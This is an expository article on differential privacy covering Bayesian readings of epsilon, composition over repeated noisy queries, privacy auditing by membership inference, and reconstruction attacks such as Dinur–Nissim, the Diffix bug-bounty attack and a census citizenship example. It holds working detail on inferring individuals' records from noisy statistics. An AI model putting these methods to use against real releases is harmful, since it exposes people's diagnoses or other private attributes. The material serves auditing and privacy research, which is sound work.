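# Repeated-Query Bayesian Attacks on Differentially Private Releases, and Their Use in Auditing Models Trained on Personal Data

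## Differential privacy and the adversary who updates beliefs

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on personal data. It applies to a randomized procedure, or mechanism, that turns a dataset into an output such as a count, a table of statistics or a trained machine-learning model. Roughly, a mechanism is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's data only slightly changes the probability of any output. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the definition in 2006. The US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census, and several large technology companies use it when gathering statistics about their users.

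The definition addresses the old problem that totals over many people can still expose one of them. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of two queries to a medical database. One counts the people with the sickle cell trait, the other counts the people with the trait who are not named X, and the difference between the answers shows whether X has the trait. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer who sees a running count of staff receiving prenatal care and notices that it rose on the day a particular employee joined. Random noise on each count hides a difference of one. But if the employer can request the same count repeatedly and the system draws new noise each time, the noise averages out and the difference reappears.

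An adversary in that position begins with some probability that the employee is in the count (the prior), looks at the outputs, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability (the posterior). Auditors can use the same arithmetic to check a system. They attack it themselves, record how often the attack succeeds, and work out how much the system must be leaking.

### Records, neighbours and the two parameters

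Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common versions of this relation. Under add/remove, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks, while under replace-one, the datasets have the same size and one record has different contents. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with parameter ε under add/remove can have a parameter as large as 2ε under replace-one. Published figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same relation.

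The privacy unit defines what counts as "one record" and is chosen separately. It may be everything a user ever contributed, one day of a user's activity, or a single film rating. Dwork and Roth point out that a recommendation system protecting single ratings can hide whether someone watched a given film without hiding that person's enthusiasm for westerns. Under pure DP, a mechanism that protects one record at ε protects a group of k records only at kε. If the unit is one user-day, someone who uses a service daily for a year therefore has a guarantee of only 365ε for the whole year.

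With these terms fixed, the definition is one inequality. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the mechanism's randomness, with the data held fixed. Epsilon sets the largest factor by which one record can multiply the probability of an output. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. The guarantee is called "pure" DP when δ is zero and "approximate" DP otherwise.

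Delta is harder to interpret. It is the small amount by which the ε limit may be exceeded, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data, because a mechanism that publishes the full records of a few randomly chosen people can satisfy the definition when δ is about that size. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) describes two very different failures that cannot be told apart from ε and δ alone. The protection may degrade gradually, to a somewhat larger ε with a small probability and a still larger ε with a smaller probability, or the secret may be revealed completely with probability δ.

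### Two ways of adding noise

Both standard mechanisms add random noise to the true answer and scale that noise to the query's sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change the answer. For a count, Δ is 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε. For a count, Δ = 1, so at ε = 0.5 the scale b is 2 and the published figure is off by 2 on average, whether the database holds a thousand people or a hundred million. To see why this gives pure DP, suppose the true count is c without the target person and c + 1 with them. The ratio of the probability density of an output y with the person to its density without them has logarithm ε(|y − c| − |y − c − 1|). The distances from y to c and to c + 1 differ by at most 1, so this logarithm always lies between −ε and ε.

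The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. For ε below 1, it satisfies (ε, δ)-DP when σ exceeds Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For an output y, the log-likelihood ratio between true counts of c + 1 and c is (y − c − ½)/σ². This ratio is unbounded, so Gaussian noise never satisfies pure DP, though outputs extreme enough to strongly favour one count are very rare. At ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 10.6 for a count, against 2.8 for Laplace noise at the same ε. Gaussian noise is therefore a worse choice for a single count, but it has an advantage when there are many releases.

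### The guarantee as a limit on odds

Both calculations use the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the output if the person's record is in the data divided by its probability if the record is not. Steinke calls this logarithm the privacy loss and interprets it as a measure of evidence. A value near zero means that both hypotheses explain the output about equally well, and a large positive value means that the record is almost certainly in the data.

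Bayes' rule in its odds form is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Under pure DP the likelihood ratio is at most e^ε, so one release can multiply the adversary's odds by at most e^ε. Converting odds back into probabilities, an adversary with prior p can reach at most

p·e^ε / (1 − p + p·e^ε).

The lower limit has the same form with −ε in place of ε. The table gives the upper limit on the posterior after one release.

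| Prior | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 16.9% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 69.1% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.97% |

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prove in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that a mechanism satisfies pure ε-DP if and only if these limits hold for every dataset, every target and every prior. They also restate the limit as bounds on the ratio of posterior to prior, which always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and on the difference between them, which is at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). At ε = 1, the largest possible difference is about 24 percentage points, for an adversary who moves from 38% to 62%. The bound on the difference matters because some critics of DP object that people care about absolute risk, and that a tripling from one in a million is nothing to worry about.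 *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) describes how an agency can state such preferences directly, by choosing how far a release may shift an adversary's odds for each possible starting point, and then derive the privacy budget from those choices.

For approximate DP, the limits hold with high probability, but that probability is not 1 − δ. Kazan and colleagues show that, for any failure probability δ′ larger than δ, the posterior stays within the limits for a slightly larger parameter, ε′ = ln((δ′e^ε + δ)/(δ′ − δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ′. In their example, a staff survey uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. A manager who initially puts the chance that a certain employee complained at 50% will, with 99% probability, still be within about 2.5 percentage points of that after reading the noisy results. Sørensen and colleagues derived similar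 limits for the replace-one relation. In their simulations, Gaussian noise broke the limits at a rate several orders of magnitude below the theoretical maximum.

### Which adversary, and what counts as a breach

All of these limits assume an adversary who knows how the mechanism works and every record except the target's. Hardly anyone knows this much, but the assumption is useful because it leaves the noise as the only thing preventing the adversary from working out the target's record. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) add in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the assumption covers an attacker who planted some of the other records.

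Assuming that the adversary knows all the other records also separates what the adversary learns about one person from what they learn about people in general. In Dwork and Roth's standard example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes will now think him more likely to fall ill, perhaps much more likely, and may raise his premium. This is not a breach under DP, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. An adversary who knows all the other records has already learned what those records show about smokers, so any further change in belief must come from the man's own record.

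An adversary who knows less can therefore update their beliefs by more than a factor of e^ε, as the insurer does, without any violation of differential privacy. For such adversaries, the appropriate comparison is between the posterior from a release that used the target's data and the posterior from one that did not. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) formalizes that comparison for pure DP, and *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) carries it out for the parameters of the 2020 census, both for attackers who know the rest of the data and for attackers who do not. Another approach still compares beliefs before and after the release, but assumes that people's records are independent. As Kazan and colleagues note, that assumption is hard to defend for a contagious disease, where one household member's record can reveal information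 about another's. A large change in belief during a repeated-query attack is therefore evidence of leakage about a person only if the attacker has ruled out that the change came from learning about similar people.

### Many releases

Suppose a curator answers k queries about the same data, adding fresh, independent noise each time, and each answer satisfies ε-DP. The probability of the whole sequence of answers is the product of the separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios also multiply. Each ratio is at most e^ε, so their product is at most e^(kε). This result, called basic composition, means that k releases at ε satisfy kε-DP, even when the adversary chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The cap on the adversary's posterior therefore rises with k. At ε = 0.1, an adversary who starts at 50% can reach at most 52.5% after one release and at most 99.995% after a hundred.

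A repeated-query attack can let an adversary learn more than the privacy bound for one release allows. This does not break differential privacy, because the attack stays within the composed bound, which covers all the releases together. An organization may have advertised the first bound without mentioning the second. If an attack exceeds the composed bound, something is wrong with the mechanism or the proof.

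The figure kε is usually pessimistic. Steinke shows that no smaller number is correct for k Laplace releases under pure DP, because some sequence of answers does reach the full factor. But to produce such a sequence all k noise values must be positive, which has probability 2^(−k). In a typical run some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, and the evidence accumulates more slowly. Accounting methods that set aside very improbable sequences can therefore promise more. Kazan and colleagues compared three of them for an adversary who starts at 50% and sees releases at ε = 0.05 each. The limit on the posterior passes 80% after 28 releases under basic composition, after 51 under a sharper result called advanced composition, and after 96 under the optimal theorem. (The two sharper methods allow for a small probability of failure.)

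For Gaussian noise, it is better to track privacy loss with a different measure and convert to ordinary DP only at the end. Mironov's Rényi differential privacy limits the Rényi divergence between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets, a distance computed by raising the likelihood ratio to some power α and averaging. Zero-concentrated DP, which Bun and Steinke introduced in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), requires this divergence to be at most ρα for every α above 1. A Gaussian release has ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), the ρ values of successive releases add up, and the total converts into ordinary DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

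In a set of a hundred noisy counts with σ = 10, each count has ρ = 0.005, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Basic composition gives a total ε of 53, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. Adding the ρ values instead gives 0.5, which converts to ε ≈ 5.8 at the same δ. The noise is the same in both calculations, but basic composition gives a looser bound because it treats each release as if it could be the worst possible release with that ε.

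Better accounting slows the growth but does not stop it. Kazan and colleagues consider a service that publishes daily statistics at ρ = 0.01 from a nearly constant set of subscribers. For an adversary who starts at 50%, the 99% upper limit on the posterior reaches 83% after a week and 96% after a month. These limits hold for any mechanism with those parameters, and a real attack on a particular mechanism may reach a much lower posterior.

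### Fresh releases and fixed models

Composition concerns computations that access the data again. Anything done to an output without accessing the data again is post-processing, and it cannot weaken the guarantee. This is because, for any procedure f that does not access the data, f(M(D)) falls in a given set exactly when M(D) falls in some corresponding set, and the DP inequality already covers that event. As Dwork and Roth put it, an analyst cannot increase the privacy loss by "sitting in a corner and thinking" about the output.

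Suppose a company trains a model with DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise at every step, and the whole training run satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. The trained model is then a single output. Its reply to a prompt depends only on the prompt, the model's parameters and perhaps some random sampling, so replies are post-processing. Even a million replies combined provide no more evidence about any training record than the (ε, δ) of the training run allows. Averaging out the randomness in the replies reveals the model's output probabilities more exactly, but these were already part of the one release.

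Further queries can still help an attacker who has seen only a few replies, because that attacker knows less about the model than one who holds its parameters. More queries narrow this gap, but they do not raise the limit on privacy loss set during training.

Dwork and Roth distinguish between a curator who publishes something once and one who stays available to answer questions. In the first case, the original data "may be destroyed" after the release. A practical test is therefore whether the system could answer the next query just as it does now if its operator deleted the personal data today. If it could, answering the query is post-processing. A statistics server that computes a new noisy count on request would fail this test, as would a chatbot that looks up users' files before replying or a company that retrains its model on the same people every month. In each of these, the next answer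 is a new release with its own privacy loss.

### What an attacker may be after

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the data. It corresponds most directly to the definition of differential privacy, since the datasets with and without that record are neighbours under add/remove. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance when the dataset consists of patients with one disease.

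In attribute inference, the attacker knows that the person is in the data, usually knows most of their record, and wants a missing field such as a diagnosis. Reconstruction tries to recover the whole record, exactly or to within some tolerance. Kulynych and colleagues define success at both relative to a baseline, the success rate of the best guess made without seeing the output. The baseline is essential because an attack that names the right diagnosis for 90% of patients has gained nothing over it if 90% of patients share the same diagnosis.

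They prove that one formula limits the success of all these attacks. Expressed using only ε and δ, the limit is e^ε·b + δ for an attack with baseline success probability b, so rare values and long records are much harder to recover than an attribute with two equally likely values. But ε and δ are a crude summary of a mechanism, and Kulynych and colleagues obtain stronger limits from its full trade-off between false positives and false negatives. For the state-level 2020 census releases, which have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^(−10), the upper bound on an attacker's gain over the baseline is more than 99 percentage points under a standard analysis, 73 under one based on Rényi DP, and 52 under theirs. A large ε therefore means that the privacy guarantee is weak, but it does not show that data has leaked.

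### From attack results to a lower bound on epsilon

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on what can leak, provided that the proof is right and the code matches it. A privacy audit estimates a lower bound by experiment. The auditor runs the mechanism many times, sometimes with a chosen record and sometimes without it, and uses an attack to guess whether each run included the record. The attack's false positive rate (FPR) is how often it outputs "in" when the record was out, and its false negative rate (FNR) is how often it outputs "out" when the record was in.

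The DP inequality applies to any event, including the event that the attack answers "in". So 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

The same argument for the answer "out" gives a second bound with FPR and FNR exchanged, and the auditor may use the larger of the two. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that such constraints on the two error rates are equivalent to the DP definition, so the conversion loses nothing if the attack is the best possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test beats one that computes the likelihood ratio and answers "in" above some threshold. A Bayesian adversary uses the same ratio to update their beliefs, so an auditor should compute it if it can be computed.

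The formula can give a larger lower bound on ε for a less accurate attack if that attack has few false positives. An attack that is right 75% of the time, whether or not the record is in the data, shows that ε is at least ln 3, about 1.1. An attack that flags 20% of the records that are in the data and 1% of those that are not has an average accuracy of only about 60%, yet it shows that ε is at least 3.0. Auditors therefore measure success at low false positive rates, such as 1% or 0.1%, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains.

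It also makes small samples unreliable. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of an attack that correctly flags one record out of N and makes no false positives. Applied directly to the measured rates, the formula gives an infinite ε, and two more trials could reduce it to zero. Auditors therefore replace the measured rates with confidence limits, using a low estimate for the true positives and a high one for the false positives. This restricts the bound that any experiment can support. With 1,000 trials on each side and no mistakes, 95% limits on each rate support a bound of only about 5.8, even if the mechanism publishes everything. The experiments in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) used 980,000 trained models to estimate the two rates and obtain a bound with 99.9% confidence.

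Those trials have to be separate runs of the mechanism, or at least separate records that the auditor inserted at random. A thousand queries to one trained model about one record count as a single trial, because the model was trained once, either with that record or without it.

An audit can refute a developer's claimed ε but cannot confirm it. If the audit's lower bound is above the claimed ε, the claim is false at the stated level of confidence. *Debugging Differential Privacy* uses the method this way to expose a flawed algorithm. If the bound is below the claimed ε, the mechanism may be as private as claimed, or the attack may have been weak. For example, a lower bound of 0.3 against a claimed ε of 8 does not show that the true value is near 0.3.

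### Three questions for any system

How much a repeated-query attack can establish about a real system depends on three things. The first is what counts as a fresh release, which determines whether further queries keep adding evidence or only bring the attacker closer to a fixed limit. The second is how the attacker computes the probability of an output given a record. This takes simple algebra for a noisy count, but for a large model it may require training many similar models, or may be impossible. The third is the strength of the resulting evidence, which depends on how far it shifts the odds on one person's record, how many independent trials support it, and whether something other than that record could have produced the same outputs.

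## One person's value under repeated noisy counts

A hospital server reports how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis. An adversary knows the diagnosis of every patient but one, and c of those known patients have it. The true count is therefore c + 1 if the last patient has the diagnosis and c otherwise. The server adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 2 to each answer, which gives ε = 0.5 per query, and does not limit the number of queries.

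### What one answer reveals

For an answer y, the log-likelihood ratio is 0.5·(|y − c| − |y − c − 1|). Any answer of c + 1 or more gives +0.5, any answer of c or less gives −0.5, and answers in between give intermediate values. An answer of c + 40 is therefore no stronger evidence than an answer of c + 1.

If the patient has the diagnosis, half of the server's answers will be c + 1 or more, and each of these supports the diagnosis as strongly as a single answer can. About 30% will be c or less, and each of these counts against it just as strongly. The two groups partly cancel, so the mean log-likelihood ratio is only e^(−0.5) − 1 + 0.5 ≈ 0.107, about a fifth of the maximum. Mironov derives the general formula, which is close to ε²/2 for small ε. Halving ε therefore halves the most that one answer can reveal and cuts the average amount to about a quarter.

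An adversary who starts at 50% can reach at most 62% after one answer. At the mean evidence, they reach 53%.

### Fifty answers

The log-likelihood ratios of independent answers add up, so fifty answers give a mean total of 5.3, which multiplies the odds by about 206. This raises a prior probability of 50% to 99.5%. If the diagnosis is rare and the adversary starts at 1 in 1,000, the same evidence raises the probability only to 17%, and the adversary needs about 65 answers to reach 50%.

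The table gives the posterior at the mean evidence, first for a server that uses ε = 0.5 for each answer and then for one that uses a total of ε = 0.5 across all answers.

| Answers | Mean evidence, 0.5 each | From 50% | From 0.1% | Mean evidence, 0.5 in total | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 52.7% | 0.11% | 0.107 | 52.7% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 74.4% | 0.29% | 0.012 | 50.3% |
| 50 | 5.33 | 99.5% | 17% | 0.0025 | 50.06% |
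| 100 | 10.7 | 99.998% | 97.7% | 0.0012 | 50.03% |

The total after fifty answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so an adversary who starts at 50% will commonly end anywhere between 89% and 99.98%. In about one run in twenty, the total is negative and the adversary ends up favouring the wrong answer. The mean of 5.3 is still far below the 25 that basic composition allows for fifty answers at 0.5.

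An adversary who averages the fifty answers and chooses whichever of c and c + 1 is nearer picks the wrong count about 11% of the time, since the average has a standard deviation of 0.4. That is roughly twice the error rate of an adversary who adds up the log-likelihood ratios. Averaging does worse because it gives extreme answers too much weight when the noise is Laplace.

### Splitting a fixed budget

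Now suppose the operator allows a total of ε = 0.5 for all fifty answers. Under basic composition each answer gets ε = 0.01, and the noise scale rises from 2 to 100. The mean evidence from all fifty answers is about 0.0025, roughly one forty-third of the mean from a single answer at ε = 0.5. The maximum evidence is 0.5 in both cases, but the total from fifty answers will almost never come near it.

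Honest users also get less accurate results, because the average of the fifty answers has a standard deviation of 20, against 2.8 for a single answer at the full budget. An operator with a fixed budget therefore does better to answer once and give the same noisy number to everyone who asks again. Better accounting is only a partial substitute because, as *A Bernstein-Type Variance-Adaptive PMW Mechanism for DP Query Release* (2026) points out, it does not reduce how often the server has to consult the private data. Mechanisms like the one proposed there keep a public approximation of the data and use it to answer later queries.

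Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, compared fresh noise with stored answers on health survey data. In their setting, a language-model agent sends a patient's measurements to an outside service, and a hostile service can request the same measurement repeatedly. The adversary combines the noise distribution with population statistics and picks the most probable true value. With fresh noise at a parameter of 0.1 per answer, the adversary's average error fell from 10.2% to 3.2% as the number of queries rose from 1 to 16. When the agent added noise once and reused the result, extra queries gained the adversary nothing. (These parameters are not comparable with the hospital's ε, because the experiment uses metric DP, a variant that protects single values and gives weaker protection to values that are further apart.)

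Storing answers to identical requests does not prevent repeated observations if the service can also request quantities calculated from the same measurement. A body mass index released with fresh noise is a second observation of the patient's height, and can reveal more than the first. For a value between 1 and 100, releasing its reciprocal with separate noise can weaken the protection by a factor of about 100. The agent in the experiment avoids this by calculating every derived quantity from the stored noisy measurements, so these calculations are post-processing.

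### What repetition can and cannot expose

The hospital adversary had to choose between two possible counts. In *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates*, Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026) ask what each additional release contributes when an adversary wants to estimate a number, such as a household's electricity use, without knowing the other records.

Zhang and colleagues use Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of the outputs changes when the unknown value changes slightly. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the inverse of this information. Since the other people's values are also unknown, they remove the part of the change that could equally have come from those values. Geometrically, each release measures some combination of the records, which is a direction in the space of possible datasets.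 Repeating the release averages out noise along that direction but leaves every other direction as uncertain as before.

Their main example uses two averages. One covers the target and n other people, and the other covers the same n people without the target. Multiplying the first average by n + 1, the second by n, and subtracting gives the target's value. However many noisy copies of the two averages the adversary collects, this one contrast is all that they reveal about the target. If half of the L releases are of each type, the smallest mean squared error that an unbiased estimator can achieve is

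4Δ²·κ_L / L.

Here Δ is the most that one person's value can change, and κ_L is the variance of the noise on one release, divided by the square of that release's sensitivity. The division by L reflects the benefit of averaging. κ_L accounts for the extra noise each release needs when L releases share a budget, and it depends on how the operator does the accounting.

| Privacy budget | κ_L | Adversary's squared error |
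|---|---|---|
| Grows with L, same noise on every release | constant | falls as 1/L |
| Fixed total, zero-concentrated DP | proportional to L | constant |
| Fixed total, basic composition | proportional to L² log L | grows as L log L |

For a fixed total of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and Δ = 1, their formula for basic composition gives a squared error of about 199 with two releases and about 4,900 with forty. Simulations with 10,000 noise draws at each setting agreed with the formula. Under zero-concentrated accounting, the error did not change with the number of releases. It grows under basic composition because an operator who relies on that looser total adds more noise than the stated guarantee requires. Their analysis extends to Laplace noise, where splitting ε evenly across L releases makes the total information fall as 1/L, as in the right-hand columns of the hospital table.

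New directions can come from changing who is included or what the server calculates about them. To change the calculation, the server might publish the average of a group's values, then of their squares, then of their cubes. In principle, m such averages, called moments, are enough to determine the values of m people if all the values differ. They cannot show whose value is whose, because swapping two people leaves every answer unchanged. Under a fixed privacy budget, adding moments eventually makes the estimates worse, because each one makes all the others noisier and high powers of values well inside the permitted range carry little information. Using values from real electricity load profiles, Zhang and colleagues found that the error typically reached a minimum at some finite number of releases and then rose. Two people with nearly equal values were especially hard to separate, with an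 error that grew as the inverse square of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their bound describes small changes around one particular dataset and applies only to unbiased estimators. It is not a privacy guarantee, and it does not limit an adversary with prior knowledge. Someone who knows that a value lies between 0 and 1 can guess 0.5 without seeing any output and have a squared error of at most 0.25, far below the 199 in the example. In their simulations, estimators that used the known range of the values could have errors below the bound, mainly when the budget was small. The theory also requires quantities that vary smoothly, which excludes exact counts like the hospital's. The bound is most useful for comparing release plans, because it shows which additional queries would give an adversary new information and which would only repeat a measurement.

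### Many different subsets

An adversary who can choose a different group for each query can measure many more combinations of people's values. Dinur and Nissim studied this case in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), three years before differential privacy was defined. Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people. A query names a subset of the people, and the server returns the approximate number of ones in that subset.

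*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two main results. In the simpler attack, the adversary asks for the total over each of the 2^n subsets of people and receives answers with an error below αn. The adversary then outputs any list of bits consistent with all the answers, and this list is wrong for at most 4αn people. If it were wrong for more, then more than 2αn of the errors would be in the same direction, say zeros in place of ones. One of the queries covered exactly the people with those errors, and for that query the list's total and the true total would differ by more than 2αn. But both totals must lie within αn of the server's answer, so they can differ by at most 2αn. With errors of up to 5% of n, the adversary therefore recovers at least 80% of the bits.

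An attack with 2^n queries is impractical for all but tiny databases. A more efficient version queries a number of random subsets proportional to n, then uses linear programming to find a solution consistent with the answers. If the answers have error E, the solution is wrong for at most a constant times E² people, so the attack succeeds when E is well below √n.

For a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100. The hospital's Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 has an average magnitude of 2 and rarely exceeds 20, so a server that answered tens of thousands of different subset queries with that much noise would reveal most of the diagnoses. Under basic composition, 10,000 such answers have a total ε of 5,000, so the attack does not violate the privacy guarantee. If the operator instead divides a fixed zero-concentrated budget of ρ = 0.5 evenly among 10,000 counts, each count gets Gaussian noise with a standard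 deviation of 100, the level at which the efficient attack stops working.

OpenDP's *Reconstruction Attack*, a worked example from an open-source privacy project, runs the attack on census records of 100 people. The adversary knows 13 attributes of each person, such as age, sex and education, and wants to learn who is a US citizen. It requests the number of citizens in each of 200 pseudorandom subsets and solves for the individual values by least squares. With exact answers, the adversary infers everyone's citizenship correctly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 added to each answer, it gets 88% right, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common value. This noise satisfies differential privacy, but the ε plotted in the example covers only a single count. For all 200 counts, the standard conversion gives a total ε of about 62 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is too weak a guarantee to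 rule out the attack.

Storing answers does not protect against subset queries. Dinur and Nissim's attack does not rely on averaging or on random errors, so it works just as well if the server returns the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a query. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020), a companion article by Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, describes how this applied to Diffix, a commercial query system that was not differentially private. Diffix reused noise so that users could not average it away by repeating or rewording a query. It also added noise for every condition in a query, so listing a random subset person by person made the answer much noisier.

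Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim got round this with a single condition that tested one digit of a mathematical function of the client number. The condition selected about half of the clients, almost at random, and changing the function selected a different half. In the trials that checked the attack for the company's bug bounty, it correctly determined a loan status for all 455 records. The company responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman then applied the same method to the pickup latitudes of taxi passengers, and recovered the payment type with more than 95% accuracy.

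A failed reconstruction attack is weak evidence of privacy. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues give the example of a server that discards a random half of its records and answers every query by scaling up the results from the rest. No adversary can reconstruct 75% of the original bits, because half of them no longer affect any answer, yet the server may reveal everything about the people whose records it kept.

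### When the other records are unknown

The Dinur–Nissim adversary knows enough about each person to define the subsets, but does not know anyone's secret bit. Often an adversary knows only what the population is like. In the hospital example, suppose there are 1,000 other patients, each of whom independently has the diagnosis with probability 10%. The number of cases among them has a standard deviation of about 9.5. By asking often enough, the adversary can average out the server's noise and learn the exact total, say 110. But that total is only 1.11 times as likely if the target has the diagnosis as it is if the target does not, so it raises a prior of 50% to just 52.6%. Repeating the query further does not help, because the remaining uncertainty is about the other patients.

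Such an adversary needs more statistics about the same people. In *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026) study a release that gives the exact average of each of many yes/no attributes over n records. The adversary knows n, has the target's full record, and must decide whether that record came from the dataset or was drawn separately from the population. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the published averages if they come from the target's record plus n − 1 random members of the population with their probability if they come from n random members.

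If the attributes are independent, this ratio is a product with one factor per attribute. If the target has the attribute, the factor is the share of people in the dataset who have it divided by the share in the population, and otherwise it is the same ratio for people who lack it. For an attribute with a frequency of 20% in the dataset and 10% in the population, the factor is 2 for a target who has it and 0.89 for one who does not.

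Real attributes are rarely independent, so the product usually counts the same evidence more than once. If ten attributes always take the same value, a factor of 2 is counted ten times and becomes 1,024. An adversary would make the same mistake by treating ten copies of a stored noisy answer as ten fresh ones. Oakley and colleagues avoid this double counting by describing the population as a Bayesian network, a graph that records which attributes depend on which others and with what probabilities. A program written in Roulette, a language for exact probability calculations, then computes the posterior from the whole network.

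They compared this attack with the product formula and with the inner-product attack, a simpler method that also uses only the attributes' separate frequencies. They measured each attack by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random member of the dataset a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows averages over 40 trials for five standard test networks and one artificial population in which half of the attributes are copies.

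| Population | Bayesian network attack | Product formula | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half repeated | 0.743 | 0.696 | 0.683 |
| Cancer | 0.744 | 0.710 | 0.688 |
| Earthquake | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.533 |
| Asia | 0.763 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| Survey | 0.837 | 0.839 | 0.815 |
| Sachs | 0.906 | 0.851 | 0.824 |

The Bayesian attack did better than the product formula on every population except Survey, where the two roughly tied. Results varied between datasets, with standard deviations of about 0.07 to 0.15, so the large gap for Asia is more convincing than the small one for Cancer. On the Sachs network, which describes signalling between proteins, the Bayesian attack's advantage was greatest when the published attributes depended strongly on one another.

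These attacks assumed that the adversary knew the network exactly, but Oakley and colleagues also tested adversaries who had to estimate it from a separate public sample. On the Asia network, an adversary who learned both the graph and its probabilities from the sample alone still reached an AUC of about 0.77, compared with 0.69 or less for the other attacks. A sample of 10 records worked about as well as one of 100. An organization that holds similar data on other people could therefore mount the attack without inside knowledge of the target dataset.

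The experiments are small, with 10 to 25 attributes in the populations in the table. Each dataset has fewer records than attributes, which favours the adversary. All three attacks became less accurate as the number of records grew, though the gaps between them stayed about the same. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not give the success rate at a low false positive rate, which an auditor would need to bound ε.

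The published averages had no noise. An adversary who kept asking for fresh noisy versions would eventually obtain these same averages, so the results for the fully informed adversary show roughly how far unlimited repetition could get on these populations. With a limited number of noisy answers, the adversary would have to consider every possible set of true totals and weight each by the probability of the noise it implies. Even without noise, the exact calculation slows down sharply for the more connected networks as records are added, and Oakley and colleagues leave the noisy case to future work.

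## Usage reports from phones and browsers: Apple, Google and Microsoft

The hospital server held its patients' true records, so the patients had to trust it. Companies that gather usage statistics from phones and browsers often use local DP instead, in which each person's device adds noise before sending anything. The company never receives the true value, and may itself be the adversary. Local DP guarantees that, for any two values x and x′ a user might have, the probability of every possible report given x is at most e^ε times its probability given x′. Since each report depends on only one person's data, the adversary does not need to know anyone else's.

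The simplest local mechanism is randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) illustrates it with the question of whether someone belongs to the Communist party. The respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and let the second flip choose between yes and no. The answer is then true 75% of the time, so ε = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1, and one answer changes the odds by a factor of 3. If the same person answers 100 times, flipping again each time, and says yes 75 times, the 25 noes cancel 25 of the yeses, and the odds of yes grow by a factor of 3⁵⁰. An adversary who started at even odds would then have odds of about 7 × 10²³ to 1 that the true answer is yes.

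Phones and browsers report daily, often for years, so their makers have to deal with this problem. In the systems described here, Apple drew new noise for every report, while Google and Microsoft had devices store and reuse noise.

### Apple's Count Mean Sketch

Apple deployed a mechanism called Count Mean Sketch on iPhones and Macs to learn which emojis people type and which websites they visit. Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, describe how it works. For an emoji, the phone takes these steps:

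1. It picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each hash function assigns every one of the 2,600 emojis to a position between 1 and 1,024.
2. It creates a vector of 1,024 bits, with a one at the position of the typed emoji and zeros everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector).
3. It flips each bit independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)).
4. It sends the resulting vector to Apple, along with the number of the hash function.

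The one-hot vectors of two emojis differ in at most two positions. Each differing position changes the probability of a report by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the mechanism satisfies ε-local DP.

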